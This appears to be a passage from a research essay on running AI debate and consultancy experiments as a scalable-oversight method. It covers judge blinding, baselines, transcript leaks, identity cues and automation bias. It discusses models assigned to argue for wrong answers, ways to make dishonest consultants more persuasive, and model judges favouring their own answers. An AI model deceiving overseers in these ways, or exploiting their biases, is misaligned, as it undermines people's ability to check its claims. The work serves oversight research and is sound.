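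### What a prior credence can and cannot reveal

No matter how careful the screening is, researchers should record each judge's credence in each answer before the arguments start. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, 91% of these prior credences were close to even, and only 3% fell outside the range from 35% to 65%. Such credences rule out the most basic failure, in which a judge has already read the story. A judge who had read it and answered honestly would put 90% or more on one answer, and the researchers could then set that session aside.

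They are much weaker evidence against faint hunches. The judges' scores depended only on their final probabilities, so nothing rewarded them for thinking hard about the first one, and 50% is the easy thing to write down. Scoring the prior credence would help only a little. Take a judge whose hunches are right 60% of the time. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, reporting 50% earns −1 on average, and reporting 60% earns

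0.6 log₂(0.6) + 0.4 log₂(0.4) ≈ −0.97

The honest report is worth 0.03 points, less than the 0.05 that a judge lost for one more round of debate, and few people would search their memory for so small a gain.

Michael and colleagues' list of errors also suggests that judges had leanings they had not reported. In 29% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Some of those intuitions will have formed during the debate, but probably not all. A judge who reports a credence near 50% does not feel confident but might still beat chance, and researchers have to make people choose an answer to find out.

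### The same questions, with judges who have not seen them

In a naive baseline, people choose an answer without reading any arguments. The 60% that Khan and colleagues reported came from 24 questions, none of them among the 47 in the main test. Comparing it with the 88% that debate judges scored therefore compares two sets of questions as well as two procedures. All the questions had passed the same filters, but sets can still differ in difficulty. Across the researchers' experiments with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without judge interaction ranged from 86% to 92%, partly because each experiment used new questions.

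The baseline is also less precise than you would expect from 480 answers, because about 20 people answered each question. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 4 points either way. If everyone shared the same hunch on each question, there would effectively be only 24 answers, and the margin would be about 20 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so a baseline of 52% or 68% on the test questions would not be very surprising. Debate's 28-point gain would then be 36 or 20 points, which is still large, but a smaller gain could be due entirely to error in the baseline.

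Using the same questions for the baseline and the protocol removes the difference in difficulty. The people who answer without arguments must then be new to those questions, because anyone who has judged a debate on one has learned about the story. They should otherwise resemble the debate judges, including in experience. If judges learn from practice what right answers in this dataset usually look like, both groups should have had that practice.

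Khan and colleagues rotated questions through four protocols, so that different judges saw the same question under different protocols and no judge saw it twice. They could have added a fifth condition with no transcript. This would have required more judgements, but it would have produced a naive score for all 47 test questions from the same pool of judges.

Position bias and low effort can distort even a well-matched baseline. People with little to go on may favor whichever answer is in a particular position, and Khan and colleagues found this bias notably higher among human judges in the naive condition than in the others. Randomizing the order of the answers keeps the bias from favoring either one. People may also put little effort into a task with nothing to read, which would make the baseline too low, so paying for correct answers is a sensible precaution.

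### Asking the same judge before and after

The alternative is to have each judge answer, read the arguments, and answer again. This needs fewer people, guarantees that the questions and judges match, and shows who changed their mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports such a comparison. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
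|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |

Debate judges' final accuracy was 9 points higher than consultancy judges', but groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. Debate's advantage looks larger, at almost 19 points, when measured by change in accuracy (debate judges gained 16.3 points and consultancy judges lost 2.5), because the debate group started ten points lower.

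A group with an unusually low first score has probably been unlucky, and will tend to score closer to average when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between (regression to the mean). Here the average across the human groups was about 48%, so people who were only guessing might have gained several points from a second guess.

The table offers a way to check. People who are just guessing again should abandon right answers about as often as wrong ones. Consultancy judges did: 44% of those who started right changed their answer, and so did 41% of those who started wrong. Debate judges abandoned 11% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, which guessing would not produce. If half of each group had started out right, the same rates of switching would have given

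debate: 0.5 × 34/38 + 0.5 × 19/54 ≈ 62%

consultancy: 0.5 × 23/41 + 0.5 × 16/39 ≈ 49%

That is a lead of about 14 points. This estimate is based on a few dozen changes of mind, but it is fairer than either 19 or 9 points.

The starting scores also depend partly on the researchers' choices, so they don't measure what the public knows. When too many participants in a group held the right general belief about a topic, or too many held the wrong one, the researchers randomly removed some to balance the numbers. This is useful for studying how people with wrong beliefs respond to debate.

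Asking judges for an answer both before and after they read the arguments can also anchor them to their first answer, making the arguments look less effective than they are. This anchoring is probably stronger when judges have to pick a side, as they did here, than when they can answer 50%. But asking beforehand could have the opposite effect if it makes judges read more attentively.

A separate baseline group avoids both problems, but it needs more people and cannot show which judges changed their minds. Researchers with a large enough budget could combine it with asking the same judges twice, as the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 for before-and-after experiments. One group answers before and after the debate. Another answers only after it, and comparing the two groups' final scores reveals any effect of asking first. A third answers twice and reads something irrelevant in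 between, to measure how much scores drift by themselves. The first answers from the first and third groups serve as the naive baseline. If the budget covers only one method, a separate group is better for measuring how accurate a protocol makes its judges, and asking twice is better for studying persuasion.

### Keeping one session from informing the next

A debate on one question about a story may give away the answer to another question about the same story, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Participants also took turns as debaters, so the researchers chose two or three people to read each story and had the others judge. Nobody discussed a story in the group's feedback sessions until every debate about it was over.

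Khan and colleagues applied the same rule to their human judges, so every trial run used up stories. They used 144 questions in seven rounds of trials before the main test, which had 47.

Judges can also get clues from the experiment's design. If every judge received as many honest consultants as dishonest ones, a judge who had believed the first several would have reason to distrust the rest. Khan and colleagues therefore assigned the consultant's side at random each time and accepted that some judges would see more of one kind. To correct for the imbalance, they calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

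Whether to tell judges the right answers is a harder choice. Michael and colleagues did so after every debate, because they wanted to know how well debate works when everyone involved is as skilled as possible, and they had little time for people to improve. Bowman and colleagues also gave answer feedback. A judge can learn from this feedback to wait for a rebuttal before deciding, which is a real skill at judging debates. But a judge can also learn that the question writers like ironic endings, which is knowledge of patterns in the answer key. A rising score does not show which of these the judge has learned.

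In this case the feedback probably didn't inflate debate's lead. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, when many judges had had months of feedback. If the judges had learned the writers' habits by then, that should have helped consultancy more than debate.

Khan and colleagues separated the two lessons more cleanly. New judges trained for a week on 24 questions about magazine articles, taken from the easy part of *QuALITY*, and saw the right answer after each. They then judged hard questions about science fiction and never learned whether they had been right. They could practice weighing quotes and stating their confidence, but could not study how the science-fiction questions usually turn out. A future overseer will likewise have answers to easy problems but not to hard ones. This design seems the better default, though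 it gives judges less chance to correct bad habits that only appear on hard questions.

### Model judges forget the session but not their training

Much of this trouble disappears when the judge is a language model, because a model starts each session with no memory of the last unless someone gives it earlier transcripts. Researchers can give it the same question with no arguments, then with a debate, then with a consultant. Khan and colleagues reused one set of 400 questions across protocols in this way, which would have been impossible with the same human judges.

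Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably included the stories used in their experiment, since the texts are freely available online. That did no harm when GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the story, but a model that can reproduce the plot from its training data would not be blinded as a judge.

The usual check is a naive baseline, in which the judge sees only the questions and answers. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% on this baseline, which is no better than chance and suggests that it could not recall the stories unprompted. But a debate contains verbatim quotes, and the judge may recall a story from these even if it could not from the question alone. Researchers could test for this by showing the judge a few quotes from parts of the story irrelevant to the question. If its accuracy rose well above the naive score, it would probably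 be recognizing the story.

Kenton and colleagues tested model judges with and without the source article. If a model does nearly as well without the article, hiding it creates no real knowledge gap. They note that this may be true of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Researchers have to repeat the check for every new judge, because a newer model may easily answer a question that its predecessor could not.

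Judges may already know the answer to a newly written question if the facts behind it are old. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people averaged about 48% accuracy before seeing any arguments, but the model judges averaged about 80%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 93%, so debate could add at most seven points. When the researchers instructed models to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy before the debates fell to 13%. But a model given this instruction still has the knowledge and is only playing someone who lacks it. If its answer changes after a debate, the arguments may have persuaded it, or it may have dropped the role.

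Michael and colleagues suggest training a model judge to predict human verdicts instead of correct answers, so that training does not reward it for remembering the answers, though they are unsure that this would be enough. A more direct solution is to use texts that the model cannot have seen, such as stories commissioned for the experiment. Such texts would also work for human judges, for as long as the researchers kept them unpublished and out of the next model's training data.

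## Keeping the transcript from showing which side is right

A judge who starts a session without knowing the correct answer can still work out which expert is defending it from cues unrelated to the question. One expert may reply more slowly than the other, write less, or sound reluctant.

Some cues are already in the candidate answers, for instance if the right one is usually longer or more carefully qualified. Naive judges see the answers too, so their score includes any help from these cues. Researchers can also screen for them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge claims about COVID-19, and used GPT-4o to check each claim for several problems, including stylistic "tells". Cues that arise during the session are a bigger problem, because the naive baseline cannot correct for them.

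### Time, length and position

Michael and colleagues released both debaters' speeches together so that judges couldn't tell if the dishonest debater had taken longer to write. This doesn't work for a consultant, who has no opponent, so a judge might notice that some replies take ten minutes and others two. Experimenters could hold back every reply for a fixed time, long enough for nearly all replies to be ready. Using language models instead of humans reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Khan and colleagues generated transcripts in advance when judges only had to read them, so those judges saw no delays. In interactive sessions, judges typically waited 30 to 60 seconds for each round, and a consultant model that reasons for longer before defending a falsehood would be as conspicuous as a slow human.

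Length can sway a judge even when it is unrelated to which side is right. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, favored debaters told to write 200 or 300 words over those told to write 100. If both sides write equally long arguments on average, this preference only adds noise. It inflates the judge's accuracy if the right side tends to write more, and lowers it if the wrong side does.

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. These limits still let one debater write twice as much as the other. When too few arguments passed, the software shortened a long one and added a notice of the cut, which would be a cue to the right answer if one side ran over more often. The software already generates several versions of each argument, so it could instead pick one from each debater of similar length.

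Model judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when Khan and colleagues swapped the two answers, yet remained more than 98% confident. They therefore had model judges assess every debate in both orders. They kept letters and names out of the debaters' instructions so that no debater would refer to "answer A" and the software could swap the sides without producing nonsense. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders had little effect on accuracy, as one would expect if the right answer already comes first about half the time. A human judge can't read the same debate afresh in the other order, so researchers have to randomize the order instead.

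Speaking order can give one side an advantage that swapping the text does not remove. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates between language models on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker, who had read the opponent's latest argument and got the last word, had a significant advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters write each round at the same time to avoid this. Michael and colleagues had debaters take turns after the opening statements to make the debate easier to follow. They assigned the answers at random, so speaking second should have helped the wrong side about as often as the right one.

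The danger is greater in an open debate, where one debater chooses which answer to defend. If that debater always speaks first and is right 80% of the time, a judge can score 80% by siding with the first speaker every time.

### Prompts, concessions and stray phrases

Giving extra help to the debater with the wrong answer, even to make the contest fair, can reveal which side is right. When Khan and colleagues added tips on how to deceive, judges became more accurate, usually because debaters admitted they had the wrong answer. The improvement might have looked like a success for debate. The researchers settled on prompts that were identical except for the assigned answer. Identical prompts also suit real use, where nobody knows which debater needs the tips.

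Models still often conceded even when the prompt told them not to. Rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led it to concede on an extra 3% of questions. Inserting a message in which the model confirmed which answer it would defend helped, as did repeating that answer when asking for a revision. Plausible wrong answers also helped, since a long story usually contains quotes that seem to support them.

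Concessions raise judges' accuracy, so researchers who choose prompts by accuracy may choose prompts that cause concessions. Khan and colleagues instead chose prompts by the debater's average win rate across the right and wrong sides. Suppose a debater wins 80% of its debates when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one, an average of 60%. If a new prompt makes it concede half its debates on the wrong side, the 40% falls to about 20% and the average to 50%. The new prompt scores lower, as it should, even though judges are right more often.

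A debater can also concede less openly, by drifting toward the other side's position in different words. To prevent this, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to argue consistently from a general view of the topic. In the debate about supersonic flight, the debater with the false answer had to argue from the view that supersonic airliners never existed. This keeps the two positions distinct, but it may also make the false one easier to spot, because the general view can be less plausible than the specific claim.

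Stray phrases can also reveal which side a debater was assigned. In some of Khan and colleagues' experiments, a second model criticized each draft before the debater revised it. The judge was not supposed to know about the critic, but debaters sometimes mentioned "the critique", and those assigned the wrong answer did so more often. This may be because the critic asked them for evidence that did not exist. The researchers told debaters to avoid the phrase and rejected any argument containing the word "critique". Their main test with human judges did not use critics, so this leak cannot have contributed to the 88% accuracy.

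A filter like this catches only phrases someone has thought of. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers judge some debates themselves without knowing the answers, which is how they noticed many of their debaters' habits.

### What earlier judges wrote

Researchers often reuse transcripts, and an interactive transcript contains the first judge's comments. Before Khan and colleagues used human debates from the New York experiment to train a model judge, they removed the human judge's last message, because the judge often wrote something like "I'm leaning towards A" in it. The human judges were usually right, so a model could have scored well by copying them.

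Less explicit comments can have a similar effect. GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated when judging transcripts of interactive debates than when judging debates without interaction. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because it could read the human judges' messages. Removing every message would make some of the experts' replies incomprehensible. A reasonable compromise is to delete probabilities and statements of opinion, and to reword the remaining questions neutrally. "Why should I believe that?" could become "What is the evidence for that?"

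### How much a leak can add

Suppose a fraction t of transcripts give the side away completely, and judges are right with probability a on the rest. Their observed accuracy is then

observed = t + (1 − t)a

This is the same calculation as for judges who already know one answer in five, so if judges score 88% and 20% of the transcripts leak, a is again 85%. For leaks to explain debate's whole lead over the 78% that Khan and colleagues found for consultancy, t would have to be 45%, even if the consultancies had no leaks. Someone reading the debates would surely notice that many leaks. Fewer leaks can still matter when the differences being measured are small. If a is 85%, concessions in 3% of debates add about half a percentage point to the judges' score, enough to mislead someone comparing two similar prompts.

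The formula describes the transcripts that do not leak, which may differ from those that do. Concessions are probably most common on questions where the wrong answer is hardest to defend, and judges might have got most of those questions right anyway. If so, removing the leaks would lower overall accuracy by less than three points.

In consultancy, the formula can understate the problem. Suppose dishonest consultants give themselves away in 40% of their sessions, which is 20% of all sessions. A judge who rejects those consultants and believes everyone else will be right in 70% of sessions without weighing any evidence. The formula gives a = (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80, or 62.5%, which is above chance only because a consultant who doesn't slip is more likely to be honest, not because the judge has any skill at judging arguments. The absence of a slip is much less useful in a debate, because one of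 the two debaters always has the wrong answer.

### Guessing the side without the argument

Researchers can estimate t with a content-free test, in which people or a program try to identify the right side without being able to follow the argument. The researchers remove the question and both answers from each debate and blank out the names, nouns and verbs. They keep the length of every turn, the time it took, the punctuation, and common words such as "perhaps" and "clearly". Judges who have not read the debates then guess which side had the right answer. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) can do the same after training on debates about other stories.

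If the cues give the side away in a fraction t of debates and the guessers toss a coin for the rest, their score is

c = t + (1 − t)/2, so t = 2c − 1

A score of 60% therefore implies that 20% of the debates leak. This is only a rough estimate, because many weak cues may produce the same score as a few obvious ones. The test also needs a lot of debates. With 200, the margin of error is about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55%, researchers would need about 780. Collecting more guesses about the same debates helps less than adding debates, because guessers who see the same transcript will often make the same mistake.

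Both people and a classifier are worth using. A classifier may find patterns that no judge would notice, while people guessing for the first time may miss cues that experienced judges have learned. The judges in the New York experiment saw the right answer after every session, so they could learn what dishonest debaters sound like. Guessers should get the same feedback if the original judges had it.

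Judges do seem to use such cues. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the judge had relied on superficial behavior in 13% of them. They did not classify the correct verdicts this way, so nobody knows how often relying on superficial behavior led to the right answer.

The number of quotes is a borderline case of a leak. The side with the right answer may quote more because the story contains more evidence for it, and a real overseer could reasonably take that into account. Researchers can run the test with and without the number of quotes. If it beats chance only when the number is included, there may be no leak to remove.

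### Badly executed lies

The content-free test cannot detect a lie whose content is clumsy. GPT-4's lies as a consultant in the New York experiment were apparently of this kind, since judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 in a badly executed lie, or get it to make a good case for the other answer. Either was a strong sign that it was arguing for the wrong answer. An honest consultant cannot give an equally strong sign of honesty, so judges who found nothing wrong still had some doubt.

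The 13-point gap could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was the consultant in only 76 sessions, so if about half were dishonest, the gap amounts to roughly five sessions. The comparison with human consultants is more reliable. When they argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

| Consultant | Judges right when it argued for the right answer | Judges right when it argued for the wrong answer |
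|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science-fiction stories (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 87% |
| People, science-fiction stories (Michael and colleagues) | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 37% |

The 88% is an estimate from the overall accuracy, assuming that half the human consultants were honest. The GPT-4o figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. Their judges believed GPT-4o in 63% of the sessions in which it was wrong, while the New York judges believed GPT-4 in 13% of such sessions.

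GPT-4o may lie more convincingly than GPT-4, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Rahman and colleagues chose judges who had definite views about COVID-19, and gave GPT-4o reference sources to cite. Their judges averaged fewer than seven consultancies each, whereas many of the New York judges had practiced judging for months and regularly discussed how to question GPT-4. The New York judges varied much more in skill when GPT-4 was the consultant than in the other conditions, perhaps because only some of them had learned how to expose it. Whatever the explanation, judges cannot assume that a model's lies will be easy to detect.

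If judges can tell which side is wrong because it lies clumsily, that counts as a leak only if future systems will lie well. One way to find out is to make the experts more persuasive and check whether judges can still spot the lying.

Khan and colleagues did this by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Consultants with the wrong answer improved more than those with the right one, and judges became less accurate. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar contrast. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win than with less trained debaters, but training consultants made no difference to judges' accuracy.

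These results support treating clumsiness in consultancy as a leak. In debate, some of the liar's difficulty seems to come from the facts, because an opponent can quote the passage that disproves a false claim. Debate is supposed to exploit that difficulty, so removing it would remove what the experiment is testing. Experimenters should instead remove the reluctance that comes from honesty training. Khan and colleagues suggest using models trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, which should be more willing to defend a wrong answer.

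The advantage of being right is harder to separate from the advantage of believing what one says. Carro and colleagues used questions of opinion, which had no right answers, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held. Sincerity might not be the cause, because the judge was also a language model and may have shared many of those views. However, when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A polished argument may therefore be as much a sign that the debater doesn't believe its side as a clumsy one is.

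*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets models argue only for what they believe, which avoids the problem of models lying reluctantly. This approach tests whether judges can catch honest mistakes, which are common, but not how they would cope with deliberate deception. Honest mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, their model judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not.

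Michael and colleagues warn against artificially weakening dishonest debaters in training, because successful ways of lying might then appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to counter them. The same reasoning applies to experiments. At the least, researchers should report accuracy separately for consultants with right and wrong answers, as the New York team did. Readers could not have told from its overall figure of 80% for GPT-4 that judges did so well when the model was lying.

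## Hiding which model is speaking and how reliable it is

The judges who caught GPT-4 lying in the New York experiment knew they were questioning GPT-4 and had learned how it behaved. Most judges know less about the speaker, perhaps only a model's name or that it is usually right, but either fact can change their verdict on the same argument.

### How a reputation changes a verdict

Suppose researchers truthfully tell a judge that a consultant is right 75% of the time. Before reading anything, the judge should put the odds on the consultant's answer at 3 to 1. The judge then notices a weakness that is twice as common in false arguments as in true ones, and the odds become

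3/1 × 1/2 = 3/2

which is a probability of 60%, so the judge still accepts the answer. A judge who thinks the consultant is right only half the time starts at 1 to 1, ends at 1 to 2, and rejects it. Both judges have reasoned correctly from the same transcript.

A general reputation works the same way, except that the judge has to guess the number. Automation bias is different because it involves neglecting contrary evidence, which is an error.

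*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

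Training does not seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. The problem may be worse for hard questions. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment on visual judgements in which people who received advice contradicting their answer, from a person or an algorithm, switched about 30% of the time, and more often when the task was difficult.

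These results show that wrong advice does harm, but not that the harm comes from knowing a machine gave it. Wrong advice from an unnamed colleague might have misled the doctors just as badly. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only the name attached to it.

### The same text under different names

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write messages in favor of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the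 human label, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Nearly everyone believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the null result.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested a live exchange, which is closer to consultancy. 403 American adults spent three rounds debating a chatbot that argued against their opinion. Half were told it was "DiscoveryAI", an American model, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one, but both were GPT-4o. Participants moved about ten points toward the chatbot's position under either name, and the data were precise enough to rule out a difference between the groups of more than 0.28 standard deviations. Before the conversation, however, participants had rated the Chinese model 0.26 standard deviations lower on qualities such as sincerity and goodwill. A survey of trust would therefore have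 been a poor way to predict how its arguments affected them.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma. The fallacious comments averaged about 3.4 when the label said a human wrote them, with or without AI assistance, and between 2.4 and 2.6 when the label gave AI the leading role or there was no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. People who saw the human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

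People were more lenient toward a human author, which is the opposite of automation bias. This matters for oversight because the author label changed ratings of bad arguments but not of good ones. The persuasion experiments could not have detected that, because they measured how much people's views changed and not whether those views became more accurate.

Other experiments report small effects in both directions:

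- In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective when they knew its source than when they thought an online worker had written it.
- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made a representative British sample think an article less accurate, but had little effect beyond that.
- In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, naming a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT as the source explained roughly 3% of the variation in how credible people found health advice, and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.
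- *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* found that people judging Olympic sports were slightly more confident after reading information labeled as AI than information labeled as expert.
- *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between short stories labeled human, labeled AI or left unlabeled.

People's general preferences are stronger than these effects. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants chose AI advice on 27.4% of ethical dilemmas when they had to pick a source in advance, and on 46.8% when they could read the advice and knew its source. Judges in an oversight experiment always read the arguments, so the smaller effects are probably the better guide.

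*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* asked licensed therapists to assess psychological advice without telling them its source. They could not tell AI advice from expert advice, yet 93.55% preferred whichever they believed was the expert's. This figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers did not assign those beliefs. The therapists may have decided which advice they liked and then assumed that an expert wrote it.

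### Study 2 of Recchia and colleagues

Recchia and colleagues studied judges who knew a model's answer, knew that it was usually right, and had time to check it. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that searching for their exact text would not turn up the answer.

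For each question, participants first stated how likely each answer was. They then read a long answer from GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), but participants did not know the exact figure.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One task was to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, and the two options differed by a single word. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of both words.

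This guidance didn't help. Participants who received it got 73% of questions right, and those who did not got 74%. In the study's first wave, with 67 participants, the guided group scored 72% against 74%, a statistically significant difference. In the second, with 39, it scored 75% against 74%, which could easily be chance. Participants in the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they also had different instructions, so the bonus may not explain the change.

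More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their own research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The guidance made people more cautious about GPT-4's answers only when those answers were right.

In their written explanations, many participants treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues also asked experts to assess the suggestions GPT-4 gave participants for the twelve questions it got wrong. The experts thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

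Some of the extra confidence could be reasonable. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts at 75% and finds no problem should then believe the answer with probability

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

But confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average, because it drops to zero for the 40% that research exposes. The average over all wrong answers would be 0.6 × 83%, or about 50%. Judges who weigh evidence correctly will sometimes become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should not rise. The average rise therefore suggests an error of judgement, although there were only twelve questions and the online evidence may have been misleading for several of them.

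The spread of scores also suggests that participants deferred to GPT-4. Anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. The participants without guidance averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A separate group of ten people, who used web search and never saw GPT-4's answers, averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but seeing the model's answers seems to have moved the scores of both strong and weak participants closer to the model's own.

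Study 2 cannot show how much of this was due to GPT-4's reputation, because all 106 participants knew that an AI had written the answers and that it was usually right. A long, one-sided argument from an anonymous author might have had the same effect. Testing this would have required a group that did not know the source.

### What identity blinding requires

Judges should not see the names of models or people until they have submitted the final form, including their answers to any questions about how good the arguments were. Software should also catch messages in which a model gives its name.

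All text should have the same formatting, because language models often use headings, bullet points and bold type that a human debater would not. The simplest way to do this is to convert everything to plain text and standardize the quotation marks and dashes. Judges should also use the same interface in every condition. Nahar and colleagues, for example, showed all comments on the same unbranded news page and blurred the usernames.

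Every judge should read the same statement about who might be speaking, such as "any speaker may be a person or a language model", because judges who are told nothing will guess. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabeled group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Judges' beliefs about the mix of speakers also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

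Judges also need the same information about the model's reliability. If consultancy judges hear that the model is usually right and debate judges hear nothing, the two groups start with different expectations about whether the model is right. In both debate and assigned consultancy, researchers can truthfully say that each answer is equally likely to be correct. They cannot say this in open consultancy, where the expert chooses its answer. There, they should give the expert's measured accuracy as a number, because "most of the time" could mean 60% to one judge and 95% to another.

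Telling judges the model's accuracy may also make them more careful, but the evidence is indirect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the recommendations were wrong. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, together with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic lights may account for the whole gain, since they warned doctors about particular cases and the trial did not test the two parts separately.

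### Why hiding the name is often not enough

Models have recognizable styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which AI had written a single text. The best of these models named the right company for at least 97% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They rarely named the exact model, and often attributed other companies' texts to one of these three. In their explanations, they associated GPT models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés, traits that plain formatting does not remove.

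Even short replies can reveal which model is speaking. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies models from their one-word answers, which works because a model that gives an unusual answer tends to give it again. Of the 96 online services tested, 92 were running the model they claimed to run. A judge who can ask any question could run a crude version of this test.

Anonymous comparison platforms, where people vote on replies from two unnamed models, have the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports matching replies to the right model with over 95% accuracy. Chatbot Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but this does not remove clues in the model's style. More recent work such as *InterPol* (2026) trains programs to distinguish models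 by their replies alone.

These are mostly measurements of what software can detect, and people may do much worse. The therapists, for instance, could not tell AI advice from an expert's. But they saw the material once, whereas judges who work with the same few speakers for weeks have time to learn their habits. Human debaters who know each other may be recognizable too.

Having one model rewrite every argument in the same style would hide some of these cues. But the rewriting might strengthen a weak argument or make a precise one vague, and it would have to leave verified quotes unchanged. Desai and colleagues also found that paraphrasing only partly concealed the identity of human authors, because the content still contained clues. Using the same model for every debater and consultant is simpler. Judges may still work out which model it is, but they can't infer from this that one debater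 or protocol has a better model than another.

Hiding names from model judges may achieve very little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to 200 medical questions, with the answering models' names either hidden or shown. The judges favored their own answers in both conditions, and slightly less when they could see the names. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own answers by 2.98 ranking positions with names hidden and 2.90 with names shown. False names can have a much larger effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference score for Claude's texts fell from 60% when correctly labeled to 18% when labeled Gemini. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but their results are compatible, because the writing may already trigger a preference that a true name barely changes but a false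 name can override.

### Should judges know what they are supervising?

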